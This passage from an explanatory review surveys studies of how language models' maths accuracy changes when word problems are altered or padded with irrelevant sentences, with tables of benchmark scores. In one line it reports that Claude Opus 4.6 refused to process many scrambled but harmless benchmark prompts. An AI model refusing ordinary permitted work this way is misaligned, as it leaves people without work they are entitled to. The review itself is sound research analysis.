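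Simple changes lowered accuracy by a median of only 1.6 points. Twelve models scored lower than on the originals, three scored the same and three scored higher. For some models, the effect depended on where the problems came from. Of the 279 originals, 164 come from MATH's training set, which developers commonly use to train models, and 115 come from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a model trained for maths, solved 32.3% of the training-set originals but only 7.3% of their simple versions. On the test-set problems, its accuracy rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 10 points on the training-set problems and gained 2 on the test-set problems. These two models seem to have done better on the originals because they had seen them, an explanation that Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed but could not test directly. It does not fit every model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points on the test-set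 problems too, and o1-mini lost less than a point on the training-set problems.

### Do the hard changes reveal memorised methods?

Huang and colleagues conclude that models memorise techniques and apply them without checking whether they fit. The drop in accuracy on the hard versions can't establish this, because those problems are more difficult than the originals, and even a solver with no memory of the originals would do worse on them. For example, the annotators raised the degree of polynomials or made numbers too large for brute force.

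Huang and colleagues found better evidence in the models' errors. They inspected 20 cases and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. o1-mini got 14 simple versions and 60 hard versions wrong, an increase of 46. If memorisation caused 40% of the 60 errors, it would account for 24 of them, or about half of the increase. But the 40% estimate is based on only eight of 20 errors, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, even if every error was classified correctly.

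The errors are also hard to classify. One original problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and its hard version changes the equation and asks for the smallest one. The answer is 10, but o1-mini sometimes gave both 10 and 13. Huang and colleagues count this as memorising what the original asked for, but the model could also have overlooked the word "smallest".

A simpler check is to count wrong answers that match the original problem's answer. Nine of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard versions matched, as did none of its 14 errors on the simple versions. For most models, fewer than 10% of errors on the hard versions matched. This count misses cases where a model applies the old method to new numbers and gets a new wrong answer, and it includes some coincidences. Still, the matches suggest that o1-mini sometimes solved the original problem instead of the modified one.

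Huang and colleagues also showed each model the original problem and its solution before asking for the altered version. They write that this makes the problem of misapplied methods worse. o1-mini's answers changed from wrong to right on 24 hard versions and from right to wrong on another 24, so its score stayed the same. Some of these changes would probably happen on any second run. The worked solution misled models on some problems, but seeing the original raised accuracy on the hard versions for 12 of the 18 models and lowered it for three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained almost 11 points.

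These scores describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard*, which collects scores from other papers, has results from February 2026, but they cover systems such as DeepMath and versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. The best scored 56.3%, well below o1-mini, so these results are little help in judging the leading models of 2026. Models have hardly any room left to improve on unaltered MATH problems. Vals AI stopped adding new models to *MATH 500* (2026), its leaderboard for these problems, after the top score reached 96.4%.

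### Problems of any length

GSM-Symbolic added at most two clauses to a problem. In *GSM-∞* (also written GSM-Infinite), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a generator that can add steps indefinitely. They credit iGSM, a problem generator that Tian Ye and colleagues published in 2024, as their inspiration. The benchmark is not based on GSM-Symbolic, despite the similar name, and the paper mentions GSM-Symbolic in one sentence of an appendix.

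The generator represents a problem as a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. If tomatoes cost $1 and eggs cost twice as much, an arrow runs from the price of tomatoes to the price of eggs. Some operations are left unstated, as in school problems. If Mary earns $20 in the morning and $25 in the afternoon, the reader has to realise that adding them gives the day's total. The generator draws a random graph, picks a quantity to ask about and counts the operations needed to find it. It then turns the graph into a story about zoos, schools or film festivals.

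Zhou and colleagues tested 18 models on problems without irrelevant information. The table shows the number of operations at which accuracy fell below 50% and 10% on the hard set, which includes unstated multiplication and division.

| Model | First below 50% | First below 10% | Average accuracy up to 30 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | over 130 | 94.3 |
| o3-mini | 70 | 110 | 94.2 |
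| o1-mini | 50 | 90 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 55 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 30 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 17 | 21.9 |

The benchmark's main score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of operations, from two operations until accuracy falls below 5%. A model that was always right up to 15 operations and always wrong after that would score about 1,400. On the hard set, GPT-4o scored 1,452 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8,574.

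Most models' accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, staying high at first and then falling steeply as the number of operations grew. A constant error rate per operation would not produce this shape. If GPT-4o had the same chance of error at every operation, an accuracy of 50% at 18 operations would imply an error rate of about 3.8%, and accuracy would not reach 10% until about 60 operations. Its accuracy fell below 10% at 30 operations. GSM-Symbolic had a similar result on a smaller scale, where each added clause reduced small models' accuracy more than the one before. The cause is unclear, partly because problems with more operations also have longer text.

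Zhou and colleagues regard the decline as a fundamental limitation, but training can evidently shift it. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share the same underlying model, and R1's training as a reasoning model moved the 50% point from 24 operations to 100. Repeated attempts helped less. When Zhou and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right, each doubling of attempts raised the scores of two small models by a roughly constant amount.

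Most models also did worse at working back from a total to one of its parts, as in the toy-counting problem, than at working forward to the total. On the medium set, which leaves out unstated multiplication and division, 17 of the 18 models did worse on the backward problems.

These results also date from early 2025. Researchers still use the generator, though not always to rank leading models. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) uses problems with two to eight operations to train and test models that get extra "offline" computation. The extra computation helped most on problems with six and eight operations.

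The Apple group also tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. In the main reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that models cut long lists of moves short. Lawsen also reported high accuracy on a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi in a small number of trials that asked for a program instead of a list of moves.

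### Noise that looks relevant

GSM-∞ can also pad a problem with irrelevant information. The generator adds nodes that depend on the real problem but don't affect its answer. For example, if the question asks for the price of eggs, an added sentence might say that butter costs $3 more than eggs. That sentence mentions the price of eggs but isn't needed to find it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a retrieval system, which selects the passages that seem most relevant to a question, could remove this noise. It could filter out filler such as "The sky is blue", but it could not tell the added nodes from the real problem.

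They padded problems to about 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested ten models. The table gives the area-under-the-curve scores for six of the models, averaged over the benchmark's three sets of problems.

| Model | No noise | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 |
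| Mistral Large | 2,508 | 914 | 564 | 319 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,542 | 479 | 395 | 356 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,236 | 401 | 338 | 276 |

DeepSeek-V3 had the best score of the ten without noise, but lost 74% of that score at 8,000 tokens and 91% at 32,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 58% and 71% at the same lengths. These losses combine the effects of distraction and length. Irregular numbers in the noise may also have contributed. The generator keeps the values in the real problem positive and below four figures but does not check those in the noise, and Zhou and colleagues noticed that irregular values sometimes confused the models. They left reasoning models out of the noise tests because these were too costly or slow to run, so the comparison excludes the models that did best without noise.

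## Do irrelevant sentences still mislead newer models?

Irrelevant sentences caused the largest drops in accuracy in GSM-Symbolic, but Apple did not release GSM-NoOp, the set of problems that contained them, so anyone who wants to repeat the test on newer models has to write new distractors. Two groups did so in 2026 and got conflicting results.

### A replication that checked its distractors

A replication from March 2026 used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a distractor, or irrelevant sentence, for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants. The replicators gave it three examples from the original paper, and 945 of its distractors were usable. They then tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using the original prompt format with eight worked examples. With all 945 distractors, the large accuracy drop reported in 2024 reappeared.

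The replicators also had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge whether each distractor was truly irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 (12%) passed. On those problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is not statistically significant. With 117 problems and accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the test could miss a small effect but not a drop of 30 points.

One distractor that passed mentions a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. In one that failed, referees later changed three of Qasim's three-point baskets to two-pointers. That almost certainly lowers Qasim's points total, so a model that used it would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

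The replicators conclude that the models were making a reasonable judgement. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a model may fairly assume it should use every fact in a question. On this view, the errors come from unclear questions and are weak evidence about whether models can reason.

### How far does the ambiguity argument go?

GPT-5.5 applied a strict standard in the audit. It also rejected a remark that some goods had been on sale for €12 each last month, although a careful reader would use the current price. That remark closely resembles the GSM-NoOp distractor about last year's prices that misled o1-preview, so the audit removed at least one distractor of a kind the original study treated as fair. Yet it kept a remark that Luis took three unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later period.

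A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the distractors. The two auditors agreed only weakly (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because one was stricter. The main result holds despite this disagreement, because the models showed no significant drop on the larger set either.

Auditing a distractor and solving the problem both require deciding whether a fact matters. A distractor that misleads language models in general will therefore tend to mislead a model used as an auditor, which will label it ambiguous and remove it. Adding a second model as an auditor can't fix this. The remaining distractors will be easy for models, whether or not people would find the removed ones ambiguous. Human solvers could settle that question, but the replication had none.

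The argument also fits some distractors better than others. A problem that gives two prices leaves the reader to choose between them. But nothing in the kiwi problem suggests that Oliver threw away the five small ones, so subtracting them is a mistake.

### A second rebuild, with control sentences

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 propose three distractors for each template. A person then picked one that left the answer unchanged but was plausible enough to mislead. For comparison, Qu and Gomes also wrote two kinds of neutral remark, one with the same numbers as the distractor and one with no digits.

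The table shows how many percentage points each addition cost, compared with plain GSM-Symbolic problems, when the models wrote out their working.

| Model | Neutral remark, no digits | Neutral remark, same numbers | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

An extra sentence alone did almost no harm. Numbers did some, but most of the harm came from the distractor's content. The human check partly addresses the objection that the distractors were ambiguous, but the person who did it was also looking for distractors that could mislead, and no second reader checked them for ambiguity.

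All three models date from 2024, so these results do not show how newer models would do. The distractors may also be milder than Apple's, since Gemma-2-9B lost 30 points here but scored 57 points lower on GSM-NoOp than on GSM-Symbolic in the original study. The prompts differed too, since Qu and Gomes gave no worked examples.

Qu and Gomes then looked for the error inside Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They took problems that the model solved when they contained a neutral remark but not when they contained the distractor. In each test, they replaced the activations at one layer for the distractor version with those for the neutral version, then let the model continue. Up to layer 22, the swap fully restored the model's confidence in the right answer. By layer 36, it had almost no effect. Other experiments suggest that the model selects its operations between those layers, so it probably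 settles on the wrong ones there.

They also identified 134 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that counteract the use of the distractor. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, while doubling the output of about as many random heads from other layers corrected 19%. This helps locate the mistake but doesn't settle the argument about ambiguity, because a model that sensibly used the extra fact would also select its operations at this stage.

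### Do numbers make a sentence more distracting?

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, added irrelevant sentences to problems, some with numbers and some without. In one GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%, and the question is how much profit he made. The added sentence says either that he keeps running to exercise or, in the version with numbers, that he runs 60 metres each sprint.

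They tested 13 models on GSM8K problems with irrelevant sentences added, ranging from a single sentence to twice as many as the original problem had. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models in percent, where "many" means the largest number of added sentences.

| Model | Original | One sentence, no numbers | One sentence, numbers | Many, no numbers | Many, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
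| o3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.0 | 68.8 | 61.6 | 66.3 | 48.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 12.0 |

Sentences with numbers lowered every model's score more than sentences without them, but the large commercial models lost only 3 or 4 points even with the most added text. GPT-4o lost 2 points from one unrelated sentence with numbers, compared with 32 points on GSM-NoOp. Evidently, a distractor has to seem connected to the problem to lower a strong model's score by much.

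The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of numbers, though. Sun and colleagues took the sentences with numbers from other GSM8K problems, while most of the sentences without numbers were general facts about subjects such as history and chemistry. The GSM8K sentences look more like part of a maths problem, regardless of their numbers. The neutral remarks in Qu and Gomes's study are a cleaner test, and numbers did some harm there too.

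Some responses suggest confusion about the task more than the maths. In an example from Sun and colleagues, o3 was given a problem about ruined castles, followed by irrelevant sentences about a payment plan and four people with paintball guns. It correctly found 44 castles, but also calculated the total payment and counted the guns.

o3's accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 88.7% to 80.7% with the most added numbers and to 84.7% with the most added text without numbers. The larger drop is between two and three problems.

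Sun and colleagues also deleted the final question from each GSM8K problem. The models still gave the expected answer 20% to 37% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign of memorisation. That may play a part, but many of the deleted questions are easy to guess. For example, a story about buying, repairing and revaluing a house suggests a question about profit.

### Distractors tied to the problem's own quantities

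Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC, a benchmark that controls how many distractors a problem contains. Like GSM-∞, it builds each problem from a graph of quantities. The generator fixes the path to the answer, then attaches extra quantities off that path. In a simple case, Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the question is how many Zion Markets Science Park has (4). The distractor is that Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets, which doesn't affect the answer.

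This design avoids most of the ambiguity in GSM-NoOp, because the question names one quantity and the graph determines what it depends on. Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, xAI's Grok-3-Beta scored 43% with 1 distractor and 19% with 15, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%.

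Those scores measure step accuracy, which requires every equation in the working to be correct and to use only quantities the model has already defined. Final-answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high. The arithmetic also wraps around at 5, so 4 × 4 = 16 becomes 1. GPT-4.1 scored only 26% with a single distractor, so much of the difficulty probably comes from these rules and the strict marking.

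Yang and colleagues also report that the error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of about 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta at five steps. That doesn't fit the model's step accuracy, because a fifteenfold increase in distractors would multiply the error rate by about 3.8, taking it from 57% to more than 200%.

The training experiments are more informative. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that the weakness "cannot be resolved with few-shot prompting or fine-tuning" on unseen distractions. Yang and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. The table shows step accuracy in percent for three of them.

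| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, distractors | Up to 15 steps, none | 16–22 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Few | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Many | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems that contained them and did not lower accuracy on clean problems, nearly closing the gap between the two. The model still failed most problems longer than those in its training set, with or without distractors, so it learnt to ignore irrelevant quantities but not to handle longer solutions.

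This is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning can't help, but it doesn't refute it, because the same generator produced the training and test distractors and the model wasn't tested on an unfamiliar kind. The claim also gets little support from the fine-tuning experiment in GSM-Symbolic, which trained a model on longer problems, not on distractors.

Newer open models can ignore whole problems if these are easy to tell apart from the one they are asked to solve. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) surrounded a target problem with others and told five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters to answer only the target. A moderate number of extra problems did little harm, but accuracy fell when the extra problems shared the target's topic and needed a different operation. Accuracy fell much further, from 89.5% to 55.1%, when the researchers shuffled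 the sentences of all the problems together. Shuffling sentences only within each problem lowered accuracy to 76.3%, so part of the loss came from the sentences being out of order.

### Harder problems and newer models

No one appears to have published results for GSM-NoOp-style distractors on models released since mid-2026. The closest evidence comes from slightly older models and from other kinds of irrelevant text.

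*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag. Only three of the changes add irrelevant text, by weaving in a second problem that the model must ignore, so average accuracy across all 13 mostly measures how well models unscramble text. That average fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to process many of the scrambled prompts.

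In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on it than when it appeared alone, while the commercial models held up better. But the models were instructed to solve every problem, so the earlier ones were extra work rather than distractors. In the middle and late layers, the open models the researchers examined still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while solving the last one. The researchers attribute the errors to this, although the attention figures alone don't establish the cause.

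A stable average can also hide changes on individual questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four general benchmarks, with the models' reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. But on the 10% of MMLU-Pro questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell most, the average drop was 26 points, after a correction for chance. That loss averages about 2.6 points over all the questions, and gains on other questions offset a small part of it.

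Zhang and colleagues also had three models flag ambiguous questions, and found that ambiguity did not predict which answers changed. The study is only indirect evidence about GSM-NoOp, because nobody would think a string of made-up words was meant to be used, but it does show that irrelevant text can disrupt a model's answer even when it contains no plausible fact to misuse. Among the GPT-5.4 answers that got clearly worse on MMLU-Pro, about 62% of the new errors were calculation mistakes.

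*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that applies GSM-Symbolic's method to olympiad problems. Entrants examine a model's internal activity to predict whether it will still solve a problem after the problem is changed. Mathematicians are writing templates for 180 problems, and one planned change adds plausible but irrelevant information. The organisers scheduled the final results for December 2026.

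The organisers' proposal includes one distractor result, in which Qwen3.5's accuracy on a single problem fell from 60% to 20%. They chose it as an example of a large drop, so it can't be used to estimate the average effect. Qwen3.5 was already unreliable on this problem, and renaming the variables lowered its accuracy just as much as the distractor did. Typing errors lowered it to 30%.
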